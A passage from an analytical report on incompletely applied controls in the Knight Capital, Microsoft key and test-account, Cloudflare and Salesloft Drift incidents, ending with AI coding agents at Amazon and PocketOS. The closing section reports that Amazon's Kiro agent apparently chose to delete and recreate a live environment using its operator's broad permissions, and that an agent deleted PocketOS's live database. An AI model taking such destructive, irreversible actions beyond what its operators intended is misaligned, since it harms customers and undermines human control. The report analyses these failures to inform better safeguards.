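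This also bears on an older dispute about whether organisations can prevent such accidents. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, draw on 189 interviews with market participants to argue that automated markets are prone to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", in which parts of a system interact in unexpected ways and too fast for people to intervene. They still recommend the practices of organisations with long safety records, such as aircraft carriers, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's. But they warn that, under some conditions, practices that make one firm more reliable can make the whole market less stable. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, for example, many firms quickly stopped trading, which deepened the fall in prices. An automatic shut-off that would have saved Knight could have the same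 effect if many firms' shut-offs acted at once.

### What changed afterwards

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost in the accident. The settlement was the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). Announcing it, Daniel Hawke of the SEC's enforcement division said brokers must look at each component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions" and what would limit the harm.

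The settlement also required Knight to pay for an independent consultant, whom it could not dismiss without the SEC staff's approval. The consultant had to do the evaluation that Knight's own reviews had left out, covering how Knight developed and installed software, how it controlled its order routers, whether capital thresholds could automatically block orders, and how staff responded to incidents. Knight had to adopt the recommendations or agree on alternatives with the consultant. The consultant then had to certify that the controls were reasonably designed and return within 180 days to check that Knight was enforcing them.

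Rules for the rest of the industry also became more specific. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, issued guidance on supervising trading algorithms in 2015, and a rule announced in 2016 requires people who design or significantly modify such algorithms to register. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page, the chief executive's certificate is based on periodic testing of controls. FINRA's 2026 oversight report added that AI agents may need new supervision, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

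The same report found that the older problem persists. According to FindKnowDo's summary, *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, some brokers set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and fail to document why they consider them reasonable. These firms have the control that Knight lacked, but if the threshold is far above what the firm could afford to lose, the control would pass an inventory and still not stop a faulty program from ruining the firm.

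## Microsoft's signing key and test account, 2021 to 2024

Knight bore most of the cost of its own accident, but much of the harm from two intrusions at Microsoft fell on Microsoft's customers. As at Knight, the company had applied its existing controls only in part, and the attackers exploited the gaps. In 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read officials' e-mail using a cryptographic key that Microsoft had planned to retire in 2021. That November, Russian state hackers guessed the password of an old test account and then read the mail of Microsoft's own executives.

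The fullest account of the first intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully.

### What a signing key does

When someone logs in to web mail, an identity system checks the password and issues an access token. The identity system signs the token with a secret number, called the signing key, to show that the token is genuine. The mail service holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If the signature is valid, the service opens the mailbox without asking for the password again.

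Anyone who steals the signing key can therefore write their own tokens. They don't need a password, and multi-factor login doesn't stop them, because that check happens before the identity system issues a token. They can get into every account on every service that trusts the key, rather than the single account a stolen password would open.

To rotate a signing key, the identity system starts signing with a new key, waits for tokens signed with the old one to expire, and then removes the old key from the list that services accept. The Board recommends frequent automatic rotation, for example monthly, which would leave a thief a few weeks to use a stolen key. The key in this case dated from 2016, and a copy made at any time since then would still have worked in 2023.

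### How a key from 2016 still worked in 2023

Microsoft had separate identity systems for consumers and organisations. It designed the consumer system more than 20 years ago, and staff replaced that system's signing keys infrequently and by hand. Microsoft gradually automated key replacement in the newer enterprise system and intended to do the same for the consumer system, but had not done so by the time of the intrusion.

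Microsoft planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed this because of unforeseen difficulties in making the consumer key systems more secure. Also in 2021, it stopped rotating consumer keys after a major cloud outage linked to the manual rotation process. The Board does not explain how the outage relates to the missed retirement date. Microsoft did not finish automating consumer key rotation, and it had no alert to warn the responsible teams about the age of active keys. The 2016 key stayed valid until June 2023.

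Stopping a procedure that has just contributed to an outage is a reasonable first response. As in the review of "svc-report-02", the visible risk lay in making a change, because a failed rotation can lock customers out at once, while an old key causes no trouble until somebody misuses it. The mistake was to stop without setting a restart date or putting a substitute in place. The long pause may be an example of what sociologists call normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a rule because nothing has yet gone wrong. However, the Board does not report how Microsoft's engineers regarded the old key or which team was responsible for restarting rotation.

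Microsoft rotated signing keys automatically in its enterprise system and manually in its consumer system, until it stopped the manual rotation. The manual process is the clearer example of a control that Microsoft had but did not apply, because extending automatic rotation to a 20-year-old system would have taken real engineering work. Microsoft also fell short of its own plan for the key, so it under-invested by its own standard.

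Some evidence suggests that Microsoft could have replaced the keys sooner. Between 24 June and 3 July 2023, while responding to the intrusion, it replaced other consumer and enterprise signing keys and issued the new ones from its enterprise infrastructure, which it considered safer. In an emergency, a company will accept a risk of outages that it would otherwise avoid, so this doesn't prove that the change would have been easy in 2021, but it does suggest that the main obstacle was the low priority Microsoft gave the work.

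### The validation flaw and the unexplained theft

A token signed with a consumer key should have opened only personal mailboxes. Customers had asked for a single place for their software to look up the signing keys of both the consumer and the organisational systems, and Microsoft had provided one. But Microsoft did not adequately update the software libraries that check tokens, so some applications accepted a valid signature without checking which system the key belonged to. Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for organisations, was one of them, so a token signed with the consumer key could open a government mailbox.

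The hackers needed this flaw to reach the State and Commerce Departments. The Board concluded that without it, the intrusion would not have affected any enterprise customer. Personal accounts would still have been exposed because the key was valid for them. Retiring the key on time would have prevented the hackers from using it against either group.

Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption. In September 2023 it said in a public post that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. According to this theory, staff had moved the dump from a protected network to a less protected one, where the hackers reached it through an engineer's account. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found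 a dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the post until March 2024.

The same group had broken into an engineer's account between April and August 2021. The engineer had joined Microsoft when it bought Affirmed Networks, a networking company, and Microsoft believes that the hackers had compromised the engineer's computer before the purchase. Microsoft still suspects that this break-in is connected to the theft of the key, but it has no direct evidence and could not tell from its logs when or how the key left the system. *Securing our future* (2025), a Microsoft progress report published nearly two years after the 2023 intrusion, still described the company's repairs as closing routes that it "suspect[s]" the hackers used.

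This uncertainty makes it unclear whether rotating keys would have prevented the attack. If Microsoft had retired the 2016 key, it would have been useless in 2023, but hackers with lasting access to the place where Microsoft kept its keys might have stolen a newer one. If the theft happened in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, and the hackers then lost their access, a single rotation in the next two years would have been enough to make the stolen key useless.

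According to the Board, the key would not have been valid if Microsoft had continued rotating keys manually, finished automating rotation, or set up an alert for ageing keys. The alert is the weakest of these measures because someone would still have had to act on it, and nobody acted on Knight's warning e-mails.

### What the hackers took

From May 2023 the group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts around the world. It downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. It could have opened almost any Exchange Online mailbox, but Microsoft believes the group chose its targets narrowly to reduce the risk of detection.

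The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a rule that raised an alert when a program accessed mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule had produced false alarms before, but in June 2023 staff followed up the alerts and contacted Microsoft. The rule depended on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought that licence, and Microsoft could not give them records it had never collected. The Commerce Department therefore could not fully reconstruct what the hackers had done in its systems.

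Microsoft cancelled the key in late June and almost immediately saw the group trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing (tricking people into revealing their login details). The group also tried and failed to sign new tokens with the cancelled key. This is good evidence that the key was its main way in, and that retiring it earlier would at least have forced the group to use methods that its targets were more likely to notice.

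Customers bore most of the direct harm. They lost confidential mail and had to investigate an intrusion whose cause was inside Microsoft. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft's initial advice had led it to suspect that the hackers were stealing tokens from those devices.

### The test account with a way into the company

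The second intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024. Microsoft (2024) disclosed the attack on 19 January and attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how the hackers tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid the locks that follow repeated failures. One password worked on an account in an old test tenant. A tenant is a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and applications. The account did not have multi-factor login, so the password was enough to get in.

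The hackers then found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more applications, along with a new user account to approve them in that environment. They then used the test application to grant the new applications a role called "full_access_as_app", which gives access to mailboxes. They used this access to read and copy mail belonging to senior leaders and to employees in the cybersecurity and legal departments. They were initially looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

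Microsoft names only one missing protection, multi-factor login. The application's permissions also point to failures of least privilege and of the separation between test and live systems, because an application left over from testing could give other programs access to executives' mail. Microsoft does not say who owned the application, why it had this access, or whether anyone had ever reviewed it, so the lack of an effective access review is a fair inference rather than an established fact. In the same post, Microsoft advises other organisations to audit the privileges of all users and applications, especially those that are unknown or no longer in use.

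Multi-factor authentication would probably have kept the hackers from entering the test tenant this way. But the application would have kept its permissions, and anyone who got in another way could have used them. Reducing those permissions would have limited the damage however the hackers got in.

Microsoft had multi-factor login but failed to apply it to the test account. According to Microsoft, company policy would have required it if the same team had set up the tenant in January 2024. Microsoft had not extended the requirement from new tenants to this older one. Datadog's figures on old cloud keys suggest the same pattern at other organisations.

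In its January disclosure, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to its old systems "even when these changes might cause disruption to existing business processes". In 2021, after the outage, it had put avoiding disruption ahead of applying its standards to consumer keys.

By March, Microsoft (2024) had evidence that the hackers had used information from the stolen e-mails to enter its source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the e-mails contained passwords or other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, so it had to warn those customers. It had found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the systems it hosts for customers. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive to US federal agencies, said that the hackers had also taken agencies' correspondence with Microsoft. The immediate damage to Microsoft itself was small by comparison. In its January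 filing to investors, Microsoft (2024) reported no material impact on its operations, although it had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer.

### The Board's judgement on security culture

The Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It cited the decision to stop key rotation, the failure to detect the stolen key, the compromised laptop from the acquired company, and the six-month delay in correcting the post about the crash dump. It also pointed to the January 2024 intrusion, which it had not investigated, as a sign that the problems had continued. It wrote that any one of the failings might be understandable, but that together they showed a failure of governance. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), an article by one of the Board's members, likewise traces the intrusion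 to decisions that gave security too low a priority.

The argument rests partly on a comparison with other cloud companies. Google rebuilt its identity system after a series of attacks in 2009 that researchers link to the same Chinese group. It now records many of its credentials when it issues them, so it can recognise a forgery, and it rotates keys automatically where possible. Amazon and Oracle give customers separate keys, which limits what any single key can do. The Board learned of these practices largely from the companies themselves and did not examine their systems as closely as Microsoft's, but the comparison shows that better protection was technically possible. Microsoft had never built most of these controls, so the comparison better supports the broader claim that it spent too little on security than the claim that it failed to apply controls it already had.

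The evidence about culture is less direct. The Board infers Microsoft's priorities from what the company did and failed to do, and does not report the budgets or internal discussions that led it to leave rotation switched off. Any company with millions of accounts will have some old ones with weak protection, and investigators look hardest at those that hackers have already found. The judgement is persuasive in the case of the key because Microsoft could hardly have overlooked the importance of a key that signed tokens for all its consumer customers, and it had already automated key rotation in its other identity system.

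The Board asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan with deadlines and to hold senior officers accountable for it. It also suggested that Microsoft put security ahead of new features until it had made substantial improvements, and called on cloud companies to stop charging extra for security logs.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its main response, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board reported and shortly before the Russian intrusion began. The company said in its *September 2024 progress report* (2024) that it had automated signing-key rotation for both identity systems in its public and US government clouds. It had also moved the keys into hardware security modules, devices designed to use a key without letting anyone copy it. Staff no longer take part in rotation, which removes the manual step linked to the 2021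 outage. Microsoft now keeps security logs for its identity infrastructure for two years, which should make another theft easier to trace.

By April 2025, Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to more strongly isolated machines and was moving the enterprise service too. According to Microsoft's summary of its November 2025 report, about 95% of the enterprise signing machines had moved. The company was also replacing the mixture of token-checking software that had allowed the validation flaw. A standard library checked 73% of enterprise tokens for Microsoft's own applications in September 2024, 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% in November 2025.

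Microsoft had allowed many unused applications and tenants to accumulate. By September 2024 it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, and the number of tenants removed reached 6.3 million by April 2025. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports that 1.4 million unused applications had been removed. Microsoft does not say alongside these totals how many unused applications remain, so they do not show how complete the clean-up is. They do suggest that its routine reviews had not been removing applications when people stopped using them. Microsoft has since introduced a system that gives new test tenants secure settings and a limited lifetime, which addresses the cause of the accumulation.

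Some of the other figures do measure coverage. Microsoft reports that it has isolated 98.7% of the credentials that could let an intruder cross from one environment into another. Even at that high rate, 1,300 credentials in a set of 100,000 would not be isolated, and the Russian hackers needed only one test account and one application. Least privilege was further behind, with Microsoft reporting in late 2025 that its programme to reduce applications' high-level privileges was 78% complete.

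The work has been slow even with exceptional resources. Microsoft says the effort in the first 11 months was equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers, though this covered far more than keys and test accounts. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed five of 28 objectives as nearing completion and none as complete. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target, three more were close and twelve had made significant progress.

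From mid-2024, Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review and tied senior leaders' pay to security performance. The Board had recently asked it to hold senior officers accountable. How much the pay rule matters depends on how large a share of pay is at stake and who judges the results, but Microsoft gives neither detail in its description of the change. In its posts summarising the April 2025 and July 2026 reports, it discusses performance reviews, training and the responsibilities of its deputy security chiefs, but not executives' pay.

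## Cloudflare's missed service credentials and the Drift chatbot tokens, 2023 to 2025

Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects other organisations' websites, applied its controls far more completely than Microsoft did. After a supplier's breach exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials in October 2023, the company tried to replace them all but missed four, which hackers used to get into its systems. In August 2025, hackers stole data from Cloudflare and many other companies using access tokens that the supplier of a chatbot called Drift held on the companies' behalf.

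### Four credentials out of thousands

The supplier in 2023 was Okta, which manages employees' logins for other companies. Hackers got into its customer support system and read files that customers had attached to support tickets. A Cloudflare employee's ticket contained a session token, which shows that its holder has already logged in. The hackers used it on 18 October to enter Cloudflare's Okta system with administrator rights.

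Cloudflare spotted the hackers more than 24 hours before Okta warned it. That week, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) wrote in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the company had stopped the hackers before they could establish a lasting presence. But the hackers still had four working credentials. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas later explained in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare had meant to rotate every credential the breach exposed, but had skipped one service token and three service accounts because it wrongly believed they were unused.

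| Missed credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Moveworks service token | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which included its internal wiki and its bug database |
| Smartsheet service account | Administrator rights in the bug database |
| Bitbucket service account | The source code store |
| Amazon cloud (AWS) account | The systems behind an app marketplace, with no access to customer data or Cloudflare's global network |

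Cloudflare's belief that these four credentials were unused was a reason to cancel them first. A stolen credential works for the thief whether or not its owner still needs it, and if these really had been unused, cancelling them would not have broken anything.

Cloudflare does not say who made the decision or which records they relied on. The four credentials may have been in its inventory with the wrong status, or they may have been missing from it. In either case, the inventory did not reliably show which programs were using which credentials. The review of "svc-report-02" stalled because the same information was missing.

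Cloudflare replaced at least 99.8% of the exposed credentials, assuming the breach exposed 2,000 or more. But the hackers could try every exposed credential, so the few that Cloudflare missed were enough to let them in, as with Microsoft's test account.

### How Cloudflare found the intruders

The hackers began testing the credentials on 14 November, almost four weeks after the Okta breach. The next day they used the Moveworks token to pass Cloudflare's gateway and the Smartsheet account to log in to the Atlassian system. Rotating either credential would probably have blocked this route.

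The attackers opened 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and 36 of about two million tickets, including some about credential rotation and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. They also created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so they could return if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November they installed a remote-control tool on the Atlassian server. Over the next day they viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 source code repositories and copied 76 of them onto that server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies had left the company but decided to assume they had. Cybersecurity Dive reported the theft of all 76 as fact.

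On 23 November, Thanksgiving Day, the hackers added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group, which set off an automatic alert two minutes later. Cloudflare's security team began investigating within another 12 minutes and disabled the account 23 minutes after that. At Knight, by contrast, nobody had acted on the warning e-mails. But it was the change in the account's permissions that triggered Cloudflare's alert, and by then the hackers had been using the account for eight days.

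Other controls limited the damage. The hackers tried and failed to enter Cloudflare's Okta system and its customer dashboard. They got into the AWS environment, but Cloudflare had separated it from its main network. They also failed to reach a server in a São Paulo data centre that was not yet in service, even though Cloudflare was not enforcing one of its access rules there. According to Prince and colleagues, the hackers reached no customer data, and the security firm CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare therefore bore nearly all of the burden itself, mainly in staff time.

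### Rotating everything

Cloudflare had missed the four credentials before this intrusion, and it rotated more than 5,000 credentials afterwards. In a project called "Code Red", which ran from 27 November to 5 January, much of its technical staff worked on replacing every credential used in live systems and physically separating test systems. They also examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, and wiped and reinstalled every machine in the global network. Cloudflare sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers, who found nothing wrong with it, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway. The whole response cost far more than cancelling the four credentials in October would have.

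But Cloudflare, like Microsoft, had an outage linked to rotation, during a routine change in 2025. Jones describes in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* how engineers created a new credential for R2, the company's storage service. They left out the part of a command that named the live system, so the credential went to a development copy. They then deleted the old credential, which the live system was still using. For 67 minutes customers could not save any data to R2, and about 35% of attempts to read data failed.

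In 2023 Cloudflare left credentials in place because it wrongly believed they were unused, and in 2025 it deleted one for the same reason. Its 2025 remedy would help with both problems. R2's logs now identify the credential in use, and engineers must check the logs before deleting an old credential. Cloudflare's written procedures now also require at least two people to validate each rotation, which had been an unwritten expectation.

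### The tokens that Drift held

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let companies connect Drift to Salesforce, where many of them keep sales records and support cases. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another without the user's password. Once a user approves the connection, Salesforce issues an access token, which gives access to the data for one session, and a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for new access tokens.

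Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App*, an older version of its instructions, shows that by default refresh tokens lasted until somebody revoked them. Administrators could instead make them expire after a fixed time or a period without use, and Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends a limit of 90 days or less. A customer that kept the default gave Drift access with no end date, but nobody has published how many did.

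According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the hackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code and added a guest user, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. Salesloft has not explained how they first got into the GitHub account.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that from 8 August until at least 18 August the hackers exported customers' Salesforce data. They then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. They had also stolen tokens for Drift's e-mail connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. The stolen tokens gave the hackers direct access to the data, so they did not need to manipulate the Drift chatbot, which press reports called an AI agent.

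The usual figure of 700 victims comes from an interview with Larsen. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, he referred to "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Salesloft said it had notified all affected customers but did not say how many there were. Nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that they were affected by the time CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* appeared the following month. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) states that the hackers compromised the applications of more than 700 organisations, but Larsen had said only that they were potentially impacted. The 700 is best read as the number of organisations that may have lost data.

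### Who could have limited the tokens

Cloudflare could have corrected its 2023 mistake alone, because it knew which credentials the breach had exposed and could cancel them. But control over the Drift tokens was divided. Each customer granted Drift its permissions, Salesforce enforced them, and Salesloft stored the tokens. Even a customer with a perfect list of its own accounts could lose data through a break-in at Salesloft, a situation economists call interdependent security.

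The hackers also tried a stolen token at Okta, another Drift customer, but failed because Okta accepted the token only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. Okta had required such limits from critical suppliers since late 2023, around the time of the breach that exposed Cloudflare's credentials. Other Drift customers could have used the same protection, because Salesloft had published the addresses that Drift used and Salesforce let customers block all others.

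But Okta says the work took significant effort, and its chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting up address limits could take days or weeks of testing and investigation. Many suppliers don't support such limits. Okta sells identity products and benefits when identity controls are seen to work, but its account of the effort involved helps explain why other companies didn't set up the limits. A firm with hundreds of connected applications might reasonably have restricted others before its chatbot.

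There is little evidence on whether customers had reviewed Drift's permissions. The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but its token still worked in August. Its security chief, Sam Curry, said the company had deliberately planned to retire the token at the end of August, after checking that nothing still used it. Waiting was a sensible precaution against breaking something, but a shorter wait would have carried little risk. If revoking the token had caused a problem, an administrator could have reconnected Drift in the four steps that Salesloft later sent its customers.

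SpyCloud, another security company, also lost data after it had stopped being a customer. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* does not say when SpyCloud left or why the token still worked. Both cases show that a supplier can keep its access after the contract ends. Companies could extend their procedure for departing employees to cover suppliers' tokens.

Curry said that Salesloft had also passed Zscaler's security questionnaire for suppliers, and probably hundreds of others. Such a questionnaire asks about a supplier's general practices, so a supplier can pass it while holding a token that would fail an access review. Curry (2025) told customers in *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident* that Zscaler had begun investigating its other suppliers.

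### Cloudflare as a customer

Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account of its loss. The hackers logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent hours over the following days learning how it was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then tried to hide the theft by deleting the record of the export job. Salesloft revoked the connections on 20 August, but neither it nor Salesforce told Cloudflare about the attack until 23 August, six days after the data was taken.

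Cloudflare found 104 API tokens for its own services in the stolen text and replaced them. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Customers sometimes paste such tokens into support requests, although Cloudflare does not ask for them. Cloudflare was in much the same position as Okta in 2023, when the theft of support files from Okta exposed Cloudflare's credentials. Customers again had to do part of the cleanup, checking what they had sent to Cloudflare and replacing any other credentials it contained.

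What each company lost depended on what it kept in Salesforce. According to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a website that tracks disclosures, the software company Dynatrace lost only business contact details because it did not use Salesforce for support cases. Salesloft suffered too. It took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, and Salesforce temporarily cut off Salesloft's other products.

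Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools and said companies need to limit carefully what outside tools can access. It did not say whether anyone had reviewed Drift's permissions before the theft. Afterwards it disconnected every outside application from Salesforce, reconnected them one at a time with new credentials, and began rotating those credentials weekly. As with Microsoft's signing key, rotation would protect less against hackers who could still copy each new credential.

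Cloudflare also began developing a product for this problem. In *Securing data in SaaS to SaaS applications*, Tremante, Sobel and Conolly propose routing connections between cloud services through Cloudflare, so that a customer could see them all and cut any of them off immediately. They write that customers' security teams currently have "no ability" to detect or react to such a breach. This claim is too strong, because Okta blocked the attack with its address limits and recorded the attempts in its logs.

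### From optional to compulsory limits

Salesloft replaced Drift's credentials, reduced privileges and improved its logging. It also stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub, which the hackers had used to search for secrets. But similar connections at other suppliers remained exposed. From late October 2025, hackers used tokens stolen from Gainsight, another software supplier, to get into customers' Salesforce systems. Okta says that more than 200 organisations had tokens exposed, and that the same controls had protected it again.

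Salesforce then moved much of the work from customers to suppliers. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* requires suppliers to turn on several protections for any application that more than two customers use in live systems:

- Each refresh token works only once, and Salesforce issues a new one when the application uses it.
- A refresh token expires after 30 days without use.
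- Salesforce accepts refresh tokens only from the supplier's listed internet addresses.

Suppliers must confirm that they have made the changes and cannot switch the protections off afterwards. One supplier can now protect all its customers at once, including those that would never have changed the default. The address limit would probably have blocked the August 2025 thefts, given how the hackers carried them out, but it cannot stop an intruder working from the supplier's own servers. The 30-day limit might have come too late for Zscaler, which had stopped using Drift only in July.

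The change took time even though it was compulsory. Salesforce set a deadline of 11 May 2026, but Lightico (2026), a software supplier, told its customers that Salesforce would enforce the changes by 25 June. Docusign (2026), which sells electronic signatures, was still introducing the changes in early August, almost a year after the Drift theft.

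## AI coding agents working with their operators' permissions: Amazon and PocketOS, 2025 and 2026

The hackers who stole Drift's tokens did not need the chatbot itself. In the next two cases, AI agents did the damage during ordinary work, with no hackers involved. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted a live system that engineers had let it change. In April 2026, another agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Coding agents run commands as well as write code, and both agents ran them with their operators' access.

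### Two accounts of one interruption

The interruption at Amazon affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, what they are spending. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a correction the next day. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's claims and includes further replies from Amazon.

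| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role (a set of permissions) gave the engineer more access than expected |
| Extent | 13 hours, one system used by customers | A "brief" interruption to one service in one region |
| The agent's access | The same permissions as its operator | By default, Kiro asks before taking any action |
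| Second person's approval | Normally required, but not in this case | Mandatory for access to live systems since the incident |
| Other incidents | Another outage, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

Amazon disputes the cause more than the events. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that the agent had deleted a live environment. In its published correction, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder quotes a narrower denial, that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

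Amazon said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. This is a fair point about the permissions, since a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment. But the role only determined which actions were possible, and if the Financial Times is right, the agent chose one of the most drastic. Amazon has not shown that an engineer would have done the same, though it says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

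### Which control Amazon already had

According to the Financial Times, AWS normally required a second person to approve changes, but the engineers in both incidents did not need that approval. AWS treated the AI tools as an extension of the person operating them. AWS therefore already had the procedure and the staff to require a second person's approval in these cases.

The approval rule's limits are less clear. It may have covered the usual process, in which an engineer submits new code for release, but not commands that an agent runs directly on a live system. Or the engineers' role may have let them skip approval whether or not they used an agent. The gap would then have been in the controls on employees and extended to the agent.

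Amazon's account suggests that AWS had least privilege in place but had set it up wrongly. If the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", somebody at AWS had a view of what the role should allow, and the real permissions went further. A careful access review might have caught the error. The account suggests that two-person approval was less fully in place. If peer review became mandatory for access to live systems only after the incident, AWS had not required it for all such access before. It may have been customary, or compulsory only for other kinds of change.

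Both accounts can be true. An engineer had too much access, the agent worked with that access, and no second person had to approve its actions. On either account, AWS had a control that it applied incompletely. Correcting the role would have fixed the problem Amazon diagnosed, but Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review and staff training. Companies often add a second safeguard after an accident, so the extra measures do not prove that the missing approval was the main cause. They do weaken the description of the incident as "user error", which blames the nearest operator even though engineers do not usually set their own permissions.

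Kiro's requests for authorisation were a separate control. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention", so they may have switched the requests off, though Amazon does not say whether they did. Even with the requests on, the agent's operator would have answered them, which is not two-person approval.

The interruption did little harm, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it, so this incident alone would not have justified much spending on prevention. The senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The same access and lack of approval could have done more damage in a more important service.

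Like Amazon, many developers check AI tools' work incompletely. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives figures reported from inside the company. An outage on 2 March, in which customers saw the wrong delivery times, led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Another on 5 March led to 6.3 million more lost orders. These figures overstate the lost sales if some customers came back later. Part of the loss presumably fell on the independent sellers who use the site.

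Reporters and Amazon disagree about how far AI tools were to blame. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the Financial Times' report on a 10 March meeting of Amazon's retail technology staff. Internal papers described a "trend of incidents" over several months, which had affected many systems at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC reported that the reference to AI disappeared from the document before the meeting.

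In a second correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents reviewed had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which outage this was, so neither figure for lost orders can be attributed to AI.

The internal papers and Amazon's correction conflict less than they appear to. The correction covers outages within a single week, while the papers described several months. A change can also be AI-assisted without using any AI-written code, as when an engineer asks an AI tool what to do and then types the command. But Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" does not fit its own description of an engineer following an AI tool's advice.

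Amazon also said that the engineer's error spread further than its systems should have allowed. The bad advice led to the error, but the damage spread because there was no effective limit, much as nothing stopped Knight's router from filling the same order repeatedly. Such a limit would work whether the mistake came from an AI tool or the engineer.

Amazon responded with 90 days of tighter rules for changes to about 335 critical retail systems, including those for ordering and payment. The rules applied whether or not AI had helped with a change. NDTV, citing documents seen by Business Insider, reports that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before installing it. Canadian Occupational Safety describes the reviews as additional approvals, and says changes also had to pass automated checks based on Amazon's central engineering rules. This suggests that Amazon already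 had approvals and rules, and was now applying them more strictly to the systems where a mistake would do the most damage.

The Financial Times had reported a different plan, in which senior engineers would approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing this requirement. A rule based on the importance of the system is easier to enforce, because nobody has to work out how much an AI tool contributed to a change. But the stricter reviews were temporary, intended to add "controlled friction" while Amazon improved its longer-term safeguards.

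### Targets for using AI

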